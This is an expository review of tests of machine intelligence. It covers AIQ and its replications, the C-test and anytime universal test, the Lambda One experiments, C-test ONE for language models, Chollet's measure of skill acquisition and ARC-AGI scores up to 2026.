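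Legg and Veness dropped the cap on total reward because they had no way to tell whether a random program would stay within it. They considered discounting later rewards instead, but this gives the least weight to the rounds in which the agent has learned the most. Counting all rounds equally avoids that problem but makes the score depend on the length of the trial, because a slow learner spends a much larger share of a short trial learning.

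### Reducing the noise

Random sampling is noisy, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness therefore looked for ways to get more precision from the same amount of computing. Spreading the work over several processor cores made the test about ten times faster, and some statistical methods also helped.

The most effective of these was stratified sampling, which groups programs by features such as length and whether they contain certain symbol patterns. The test draws more programs from groups in which the agent's scores vary widely, then weights each group by its known share of all programs so the extra draws don't distort the average. Stratification made the test roughly four times as efficient.

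Another method was to run every program twice, once with each sign, so that some of the luck cancels out. Almost all of the luck cancels out for an agent that acts at random, but for the other agents the gain was typically less than a factor of 1.5.

When comparing two agents, A and B, it also helps to give both the same programs, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

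Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose two agents' scores each have a standard error of 1 point. If the agents are tested on separate samples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If they share a sample and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.45 points.

### How the first agents ranked

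Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq records the average reward for each action, ignores all observations, and usually picks the action with the best average.
- Q(0) is a basic version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward.
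- HLQ(λ) is a variant of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a much more expensive program that approximates AIXI.

Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs in each test, except for MC-AIXI, which required too much computation for this. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the order listed, with MC-AIXI at the top, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness suggest that MC-AIXI's complex model of the world takes a long time to learn. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short trials, but did not succeed.

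MC-AIXI has one setting for how much it searches before each action and another, the context depth, for how much recent history its model can use. In trials of 50,000 rounds, more search consistently raised its AIQ. Increasing the context depth seemed to stop helping at 8, although the margins of error were too wide to be certain. Legg and Veness thought larger depths might help in longer trials.

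They also varied the reference machine by using 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, giving the observations more cells, and swapping the order of reward and observation on the tape. Larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning, but the results were otherwise much the same. Discounting gave results similar to those of shorter trials.

The sensible ranking is encouraging, but part of it was almost guaranteed. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and Legg and Veness searched for the best settings for each agent. A good enough search will therefore put Q(λ) at least level with Q(0), apart from noise, whatever the test measures. MC-AIXI approximates the agent that scores highest on Υ by definition. Its first place suggests that AIQ behaves like Υ, but is not evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct",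 and claim only that the theory behaves as expected when suitably approximated.

### Repeating the experiment

Ondřej Vadinský made the most thorough check so far by rerunning the test with new samples of programs. His slides in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016) give the difference between each new score and the original. For Freq and the three versions of Q-learning, the scores differed by at most 1.4 points at any trial length. At 100,000 rounds, all four scored about one point lower than before, which is what a slightly harder sample would produce.

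MC-AIXI was less consistent. It scored 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, with margins of about ±1.8 points. Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it. Ranked by their best scores, the agents were in the same order as in the original.

In another experiment, Vadinský varied the number of symbols. Unlike Legg and Veness, he found that scores fell as the number rose, except for Freq's, and that the order of the agents changed. MC-AIXI was affected most. Vadinský had used the same five configurations of each agent on every version of the machine, and suggests that they may have been too finely tuned to five symbols. If so, the new order partly reflects the tuning. Adding observation cells had no significant effect on average scores, as Legg and Veness had found, although MC-AIXI's rank again changed somewhat.

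Vadinský also tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI. Their average AIQ at 100,000 rounds was 47.5, but when Vadinský statistically grouped similar settings, the group averages ranged from about 27 to 52. An agent's score can therefore depend heavily on its settings. A fair comparison of two agents requires a lot of computation to search for the best settings for each, and the search may still miss them.

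Configurations that planned only one round ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned further averaged 49.5. This agrees with Legg and Hutter's argument that an agent needs to look beyond the next reward. However, the results do not support the idea that greater context depth helps in longer trials. Among configurations that planned further ahead and explored less over time, those with a depth of 8 averaged 51.9, and those with depths of 16 and 32 averaged 50.0.

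Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, concludes that AIQ seems to be reliable but has several limits. It depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. It also finds only small differences between agents, perhaps because the environments are not complex enough. The standard test does seem reliable when repeated with the same agents and settings. Neither study provides much evidence of reliability across reference machines, because both used only versions of BF. Using the C-test's language with added input and output instructions, as Legg and Veness suggested, would have given a more independent check.

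### What the environments demand

AIQ's validity depends largely on the tasks in its random programs. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who helped to design the C-test, criticizes both Υ and Legg and Veness's approximation of it in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), writing that "simple uninteresting environments dominate the measure".

Program lengths give this some support. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 acceptable programs, and almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. A significant share had 20 or more because, although any particular program of that length is extremely unlikely, there are very many of them. If the end symbol had a one in ten chance on each draw, about 12% of programs would run past 20 symbols, before any filtering.

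When Legg and Veness tested the HLQ agent, stratified sampling halved the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer, to about 20%, and concentrated on programs with 20 to 40 symbols. This shift happens when scores vary less on short programs than on long ones, so the short programs were adding relatively little information about the agent.

Legg and Veness looked at some of the programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols did not produce very interesting environments. Many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them, but code that is hard to read can still do something trivial. Vadinský identified several kinds of program that test very little. In some, chance alone determines the reward. Others never give the agent an observation, so an agent that ignores observations, like Freq, is at no disadvantage. Vadinský proposed searching for such programs automatically, and a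 second paper in 2018 used this kind of analysis to improve the environments.

These programs also make scores hard to interpret. An AIQ of 50 is halfway between random play and the top of the scale, but no agent can reach 100 if some environments give rewards at random. Vadinský lists the difference between the theoretical maximum and what an agent can achieve in practice as an open issue. If the practical maximum is not far above 50, the scores may differ so little because all the agents are close to it.

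The survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) similarly criticizes tests that draw on all computable environments. Most of these environments don't separate good agents from bad ones, because every agent gets the same score or gets stuck after a few steps. The survey adds that such tests may be useful for ranking machines, but nobody can validate them as tests of intelligence without comparing machines with humans or animals.

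No such comparison exists for AIQ, and the standard test would be far too long for a person. Even with 1,000 rounds per program and one action a second, 10,000 programs would take about 2,800 hours. A person would also have to learn everything from meaningless symbols, and a low score might reflect boredom. It would be more practical to check whether agents with a higher AIQ also do better on unrelated tasks, such as playing video games or controlling a robot. Legg and Veness did not do this, and neither did Vadinský when reproducing their work.

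### Newer agents

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, later applied the test to two deep learning agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Both learn by gradually adjusting the probabilities of their actions. With enough training, their highest scores were comparable to those of Q-learning. In short trials the differences were large. Both agents started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG, as Vadinský and Zeman expected from earlier research. They take these findings as evidence that AIQ is useful.

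The agreement about learning speed counts in the test's favour, since the expectation came from research outside AIQ. The tie in the long trials is less reassuring, because the test doesn't measure one of the main advantages of deep learning. A neural network is particularly useful when observations are rich, as with camera images, because almost no image appears twice and a table of past observations is of little help. In AIQ's standard version, the observation is one of five symbols, which a table handles easily.

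Software faults can also affect the scores. *AIQ-POA*, xvado00's published code for the two agents, reports that both sometimes produce invalid numbers. The most likely cause is that in some environments a change of policy makes almost no difference to the reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The errors become more frequent when the agents update their policies after fewer rounds, and they noticeably reduce performance when the agents update every ten rounds. The scores then depend partly on how well the software handles such environments.

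### Language models and adoption

Nobody appears to have published an AIQ score for a large language model, and no major AI company or government evaluator is known to use the test. Some unrelated tests share the abbreviation. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical intelligence test of artificial systems, despite its known limitations, but it has remained a research tool. Hernández-Orallo used a new version of the C-test, not AIQ, to test twelve language models in 2026.

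The computation required may be one reason. A full test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 rounds each requires a billion actions, which is manageable for an agent that looks up each action in a small table, but not for a language model that has to generate text every time. A tester could use 100 programs instead, but the margin of error would then be ten times as wide, which could easily hide the modest AIQ differences between agents. Shorter trials would also reduce the computation, but they can change the ranking, as they did with MC-AIXI.

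With a language model, it would also be unclear what counts as the agent. The model could write a program to play on its behalf, or work out the environment's code from a few rounds of play. Either might be very intelligent, but the model's score would depend on the tools and instructions the tester provided, much as MC-AIXI's score depended on its settings.

Researchers have begun to train models on programs similar to AIQ's. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a system that generates programs in a BF-like language and, like AIQ, limits how long each program can run. Training on these programs would expose a model to the kind of code that defines AIQ's environments, so a high AIQ score might partly reflect that exposure.

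## Tests built from tasks of known complexity

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test (the C stands for comprehension), whose questions look like the letter series in ordinary IQ tests. They calculated the difficulty of every question before using it, whereas AIQ scores an agent on thousands of random programs whose individual complexity is unknown.

### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

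Short programs on a minimal register machine, a model of a processor with only a few simple instructions, generate the series. The difficulty of a series, k, is its Kt on this machine. Kt depends on a program's running time as well as its length. At k = 9, a person might see a, d, g, j and have to answer m, because each letter is three places after the one before. At k = 12, the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x interleaves a sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) with one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

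Kt is more directly related to difficulty than K is. Levin devised a search that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. The search finds a program of length l that runs for t steps within about 2^l × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t, the quantity that Kt minimises. For example, finding a 12-bit program that runs for 16 steps takes about 2^16, or 65,000, steps. Kt therefore reflects how much work a solver must do if it knows only the machine's instructions.

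The designers rejected any series that two similarly short rules would continue differently. The series a, b, b, c, c continues with c under the rule "write the nth letter n times" but with d under the rule "write a once and every later letter twice". The programs for these rules are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly right. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable because every short program that produces it continues with b. Hernández-Orallo calls this requirement unquestionability. It also makes the answers depend less on the reference machine, since a small change in program lengths cannot make a much longer explanation the shortest.

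Grading takes a lot of computation, such as two trillion runs for one 15-symbol program, and each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates. This limits how hard the items can be, although the designers need to grade each item only once. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence then known to have produced a usable test.

### What people scored

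The test given to people used items from k = 7 to k = 14. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that easier items looked trivial and harder ones were a real challenge for the designers themselves. The scoring formula, which Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, sets out, adds up the results at each level:

I(π) = Σ k^e × (share of items of difficulty k that π gets right)

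The exponent e determines how much more the harder items count. Suppose someone solves every item up to k = 10 and none beyond. With e = 0, all eight levels count equally and the person gets half the available points. With e = 1, they get 34 of 84 points, or about 40%. Either way, hard tasks count at least as much as easy ones, whereas Υ gives complex tasks very little weight.

People got fewer items right as k rose, and those who did well also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the correlation strong, but they call the experiment amateur and acknowledge that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. The fall in scores as k rose is more informative, because k came from the programs alone, not from data on which questions people find hard.

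### A short program with a near-average IQ

The C-test was also meant for machines. Before its designers tried it on any, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) reported how a program of about 960 lines did on twelve IQ tests. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

The program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question. For a series, it checks a few standard rules, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or the Fibonacci rule, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For questions about incomplete words, it searches a list of about 25,000 words. Sanghi and Dowe had to reformat most of the questions first. For types that the program could not handle, such as pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing.

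The program's average IQ score was 96, close to the human average of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on general knowledge and language.

The program also did slightly better than humans on the C-test, and solved some items of high complexity k. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe this result as "a fatal torpedo" to their research plan.

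The values of k could still be correct despite this result, because Kt describes the difficulty for a search that starts from nothing, and Sanghi and Dowe had studied many IQ tests and built the common rules into their program. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that a program limited to arithmetic and geometric series will score some points whenever such series make up a relevant share of the test. An examiner who does not know what the programmer put in cannot tell whether a high score comes from a general ability to find patterns or from a short list of them.

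This also undermines the evidence from people. The correlation with IQ supports the C-test's validity for humans, in whom skill at completing series goes with many other skills. The Perl program lacked that range of skills. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that series completion is closely tied to general intelligence in people, yet simple programs do it well. They also note that people can read distorted letters with almost no thought, although this was difficult for the software of the time. They add that a correlation requires a population, and machines have no standard one.

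### The anytime test

Another limitation of the C-test is that it requires no planning, because the answers have no effect on what comes next. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) therefore adopted Legg and Hutter's interactive environments and tried to turn Υ into a practical test. They call the test "universal" because it is meant to suit any biological or artificial system, however intelligent or slow, and "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

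They first required each environment to be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent can still affect its reward within a set number of actions. This rules out the "heaven" and "hell" that Leike and Hutter later used in their proofs. It also rules out games such as draughts, which has positions where every move loses, unless the scoring is changed, for example so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25. Environments must also be balanced, with rewards between −1 and 1 and an expected reward of 0 for an agent that acts at random.

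The agent's score is its average reward per round. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward because the cap tends to put most of the reward in the first few rounds, which favours hasty agents. With a capped total, every agent's average would also approach zero as the number of rounds grew.

K is replaced by a version of Kt that counts the slowest response instead of the total running time:

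Ktmax(μ, n) = min { l(p) + log₂ (longest response time of p in the first n rounds) }, over all programs p for μ

An environment with a short program still has a high complexity if it sometimes takes a very long time to respond to the agent. The limit of n rounds makes this complexity computable, though computing it may still take a lot of time.

The test adapts the difficulty to the agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculated that about 16 environments would carry roughly 95% of the weight in Υ, but giving everyone complex environments would waste time on weak agents. Their algorithm starts with a complexity of 1 and a trial of one microsecond. After each environment, it makes two changes:

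new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new trial length = old trial length × 1.5

An agent that earns 0.6 at complexity 10 moves up to 13, while one that earns −0.4 drops to 8. Because the change in complexity is proportional to the reward, an agent cannot return to easy environments by failing a little on purpose. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the average reward over all environments.

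The short early trials let the test find the speed of an unknown agent, but they distort the score of a slow one. In 20 minutes the algorithm gets through about 50 environments, and roughly 35 of these last less than a second. A person would score 0 in most of those because they would not have time to act. Someone who averaged 0.6 in the remaining 15 would end up with only about 0.18 overall. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that speed matters more in a short test. They suggest starting with longer trials if the examiner knows something about the agent, and offer a version that counts rounds instead of seconds. But starting with trials of different lengths makes scores harder to compare, and the reason for having one test for everybody was to make them comparable.

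In a timed trial, an agent could also cheat by acting at random until its average happened to be positive and then stopping. The test counters this by ignoring the most recent actions of an agent that has stopped. If an agent makes ten moves in the first six seconds of a one-minute trial and then stops, only the first move counts, because six seconds is a tenth of the trial.

### Lambda One: people against Q-learning

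The anYnt project set out to build such tests. Its prototype, Lambda One, uses a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around it in repeating patterns. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell, and Evil leaves a negative one. The agent moves at the same time and collects any reward in the cell where it lands, so it does best by working out Good's pattern and following it.

*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes a test of seven environments with three to nine cells each. The smallest lasts 20 steps and each larger one lasts ten steps more than the one before, for a total of 350. At the paper's estimate of four seconds per action, a person needs about 23 minutes. The human version marks the characters with neutral symbols so that people can't guess from appearance which one is Evil.

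The project tested Q-learning, the standard learning method that Legg and Veness also used, at several levels of complexity. Q-learning's rewards varied with the calculated difficulty as expected, and it differed clearly from an agent that acted at random. In another experiment, published in 2011, people and Q-learning acted in the same environments, and the people did not show the expected advantage.

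Insa-Cabrera and colleagues offer several explanations. The environments were simple enough for Q-learning to store much of what it needed in a table. For example, there are only 18 ways to place the agent, Good and Evil in three cells, although there are 648 in nine. Good and Evil did not react to the agent, and there was no noise. Each exercise was independent of the others, so people could not use what they had learned in one to do better in the next.

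These explanations are plausible, but they reveal a problem with the whole approach. The project kept the environments simple partly so that it could derive their complexity, and that simplicity helped Q-learning's table. In the first experiment, harder tasks produced lower scores, so the test looked sound. Only the comparison with people, who can do far more than Q-learning outside the test, showed that the test was missing something important. However, Lambda One did not adapt to the agent, so the experiment did not try out the full anytime test.

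### Complex tasks with simple solutions

An environment may be far more complex than anything the agent needs to do in it, so grading environments by complexity can overstate their difficulty. The C-test avoids this problem because the program that generates a letter series is also the solution. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is simple unless the agent takes a particular sequence of actions, which leads to a complex region. If the sequence consists of 20 choices between two actions, an agent that acts at random has about a one in a million chance of finding the region.

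In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes to measure the difficulty of a task by its simplest adequate solution:

h(μ) = min { l(π) : the expected result of π in μ is at least 1 − ε }

Results run from 0 to 1, and ε is the shortfall the examiner tolerates. A task that rewards every action has the lowest possible difficulty, and a task that no policy can do has infinite difficulty. An 80-bit policy cannot succeed at a task with a difficulty above 80, because its success would mean the difficulty was 80 or less. Every agent's results therefore fall to zero at some level, so an examiner can add up the results from all levels without the ever smaller weights that Υ needs for harder tasks.

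This definition of difficulty is better, but it requires searching through policies, and Hernández-Orallo considers a search among policies of 200 bits really challenging. The guarantee also means little for a language model, whose parameters take up billions of bits, because no examiner could grade tasks near that level.

Games are a possible source of ready-made tasks. In 2011, Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed sampling games written in a special description language, as a finite-time version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had considered using about 90 existing games in a similar way. They found that finding the shortest description would be hard even for noughts and crosses, which takes about 40 rules to describe, so they suggested counting the rules instead. But a game with few rules, such as Go, can still be hard to play.

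### Asking language models for the program

In newer tests, a language model has to write a program that produces a given piece of data. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) uses audio, text and DNA, and rewards short programs. An answer is easy to check by running the program. If it reproduces the data, its length is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity in that programming language. The test was extremely hard for Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, both long superseded.

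The same work also trained models on automatically generated pairs of programs and sequences, and these models compressed such synthetic data better than existing methods. As with the Perl program, their advantage may partly come from familiarity with the rules used to generate the data. A poor score on real data is hard to interpret because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

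SuperARC, another recent test, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences. According to Hernández-Orallo, its main finding is that language models usually return the equivalent of "print the sequence". He objects that SuperARC does not exclude sequences with rival continuations, and that it treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. Although he designed a competing test, his first objection matters for any item that asks for a continuation. Printing the sequence is not always a failure, because it is close to the best answer when a sequence has no short program.

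### C-test ONE

Hernández-Orallo's own successor to the C-test, published in October 2026, uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are instructions in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An instruction's length in bits depends on how predictable the model finds its words, given the part of the series already shown. Its running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model generates to carry it out:

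Kt(s | t) = min { cost of p given t + log₂ (tokens generated) }, over instructions p that make the model continue t with s

If the model continues 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 correctly without any instruction, the first term is zero. Difficulty therefore depends on what an educated reader of English already knows. The original C-test was designed to avoid relying on such knowledge, but Hernández-Orallo considers relying on it a sensible way to settle the choice of machine, and accepts that this brings a bias towards English and Western culture.

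Another language model generates the rules, which combine recalled facts with transformations. One example is the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N and so on. The same model searches for shorter instructions and for other rules that fit the terms shown. "Repeat H, H, L, B, B, C forever" fits the first six terms but fails at the seventh, so the item has to show at least seven terms to exclude it. This guided search avoids running trillions of programs, but it may miss the shortest instruction, in which case the calculated difficulty is too high.

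With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 51 of the original 151 items passed every check. Twelve models then had to give the next five terms of each series, and an answer counted only if all five were right. Success fell as an item's Kt rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch's Capability Index, an independent ranking based on many benchmarks, and their ability scores on the test and the index had a correlation of 0.76. This is some external evidence that the test is valid, although ten models that differ widely in strength would probably rank similarly on many hard tests.

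The results give little support to Kt in particular. Leaving out the running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, which is unsurprising, since even 1,000 tokens add 10 bits on a scale that reaches 380. A much cruder measure, the improbability of the visible part of the series under the reference model, has a correlation of −0.68.

The test's most useful feature is that a weak model can help set questions for a stronger one, because generating a series from a rule is easier than finding the rule. According to the fitted curve, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, falls below one third at 190 bits. The hardest item is at 380 bits, so Hernández-Orallo sees room to measure future models, but concedes that few items fall in this range.

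He also repeated the grading with two other reference machines. For four of the models, the table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which the model's fitted success rate falls to two thirds.

| Reference machine | Items that passed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 194 | 176 | 167 | 88 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 129 | 119 | 116 | 69 |
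| Phi-4 | 38 | 125 | 128 | 130 | 59 |

Haiku scores well below the other three on every machine. The order of those three reverses on Phi-4, but with only 38 items, gaps of two or three bits may well be noise. The scores themselves are less stable than the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 194 bits on one machine and 125 on another, and the higher figure is slightly beyond the hardest item that Qwen3-8B could certify. The scores differ partly because the sets of items differ, and partly because Qwen3-8B fails to carry out many of the short instructions that work on Qwen3-14B. A score in bits therefore means little unless the machine is named.

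## Chollet's measure of skill acquisition and the ARC benchmarks

The 960-line program reached a near-average IQ because its programmers knew what kinds of question to expect. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a definition of intelligence meant to address this problem. The paper contains a formula that no program can evaluate and a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which became one of the most closely watched tests in AI.

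### Buying skill

AI researchers usually rate a system by its skill at some task, such as chess. Chollet objects that a developer can raise skill without making the system better at learning, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by training it on more data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of the system being opened to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

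ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, describes this as "buying" skill with priors (what a system knows before training) or training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given scope of tasks. If two systems become equally skilled, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

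### The formula

Chollet distinguishes the learner from what it learns. During training, the system interacts with a task and produces a "skill program", which is then tested without further help from the system.

Let S be the shortest program that meets the tester's performance threshold on the task. The formula uses conditional complexity to compare S with the information available to the system. The conditional complexity K(S | x), which Chollet writes as H(S | x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it can read x. It is close to zero if x contains S and about K(S) if x is irrelevant.

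The first term is generalization difficulty:

GD = K(S | S′) / K(S)

S′ is the shortest program that gives the best possible results on the training examples. Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers. If every training list has two numbers, S′ is "swap the two if the first is larger", which is of little use for a list of twenty, so GD is high. If the training lists come in all lengths, S′ is a general sorting method, and GD is close to 0.

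The second term measures priors, as the share of S that the system's starting state already supplies:

P = [K(S) − K(S | starting state)] / K(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. An encyclopedia in the system's memory adds almost nothing to P if it does not help with sorting.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up over the steps t:

E = Σ [K(S | state at t) − K(S | state at t, data at t)] / K(S)

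Data that the system has already absorbed add nothing, but data it has forgotten count again if it receives them again.

The intelligence of a system is then an average over the tasks in the scope:

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required skill, w is the value the tester puts on the task, and the sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to θ, each weighted by its probability. Roughly, intelligence is skill times generalization, divided by priors plus experience.

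Suppose S is 100 bits long and S′ supplies half of it, so GD is 0.5. System A starts with 20 relevant bits and gets 30 more from training, so its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. System B also starts with 20 relevant bits but needs 80 more from training, so its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. In practice B would score lower than this, because the extra examples would bring S′ closer to S and reduce GD.

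Chollet defines another version of GD in which the program can also read the system's starting state. A huge lookup table of correct answers can score close to the maximum on Υ, but it scores about zero on Chollet's measure with this version of GD, because P is near 1 and GD is near 0.

### Why nobody can calculate it

Every term depends on K and on finding the shortest program that does a task well enough, and neither is computable. The terms are also harder to approximate than K alone. Any working solution gives an upper bound on K(S), but P and E are differences between complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. For a language model, the starting state would also include billions of parameters, which nobody knows how to search for relevant information.

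The formula is also underspecified, because the tester has to choose the scope, the weights, the required skill, the probabilities of the training courses and the reference machine. Dividing by K(S) turns the terms into fractions but does not cancel the effect of the reference machine.

Some readers doubt the ideas behind the formula. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) calls the notion of a prior overrated and mathematically convenient, and doubts that the human mind works with priors. This doubt is fair for people, since nobody can say how many bits of a puzzle's solution a person already knows before starting it.

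### What the puzzles measure

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, for example by keeping only the largest shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid. The score is the share of tasks solved.

The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people acquire very early in life. It covers basic geometry and counting, and the understanding that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. The 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, both use this puzzle format. The third version uses small video games instead. The table compares all three with the formula.

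| Term in the formula | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Measured, as the share of tasks solved | Measured, as levels completed |
| Priors | Tasks need only Core Knowledge, but nobody measures what a system knows | The same |
| Experience | Fixed at a few examples per task, with earlier training uncounted | Estimated from the number of actions, with earlier training uncounted |
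| Generalization difficulty | Not measured; the designers rely on unique, hidden tasks | Not measured; the hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones |
| Scope and weights | Chosen by the designers | Chosen by the designers |

A benchmark designer can control the priors that a task requires much better than the priors that a test-taker has. A task can require only Core Knowledge, but a system may start with a library of grid transformations or a memory of similar puzzles. Chollet listed other weaknesses of ARC, including that it does not quantify generalization and that nobody had established its validity.

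Boopathy, Liu and colleagues later proposed a way to fill the first gap in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*. Their measure is the information needed to generalize well on a task minus the information that the training data provide. This resembles Chollet's idea, but they describe their measure as the first of its kind that does not depend on a particular model, which suggests that they did not consider his formula usable. The ARC Prize Foundation's description of ARC-AGI-3 does not use their measure.

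ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Reporting cost is sensible, but Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computing time and money.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 does not tell players the rules or the goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must find out by experiment what they do and how to win. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how it scores each completed level:

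level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

The number of actions is the benchmark's closest estimate of any term in the denominator of Chollet's formula, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency of action with efficiency of learning, though the two are not quite the same. Walking down a long corridor towards a known exit provides no new information, so it adds nothing to E, but each step lowers the score. A model can also think between moves, generating any amount of text, without affecting its score.

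The launch paper contrasts people, who can solve 100% of the games, with AI systems that scored below 1%, but these figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, while the AI score depends on squared efficiency. A person who completed every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. The gap between people and AI systems was still very large, but not every player would score near 100%.

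### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| | 2024 | Best result in that year's competition | 53.5% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC | 24% |
| | Late 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
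| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning preserved |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning preserved |

The first winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations, as most successful programs did for the next three years. The 2024 result came from training a neural network further on each puzzle during the test. Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. The launch paper for *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that the benchmark has predictive power, because the same ability to reason later made coding agents useful. This is some external evidence of validity, though scores on a mathematics or programming test would also have risen when reasoning models arrived.

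ARC-AGI-1 is now too easy to separate the best systems. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 at 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, and the designers tested them on more than 400 people. The 2025 competition winner spent $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives costs per task of $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%, and $30 for Poetiq, which scored 54%.

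A year later, in the last ARC-AGI-2 competition, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using a system that runs without an internet connection.

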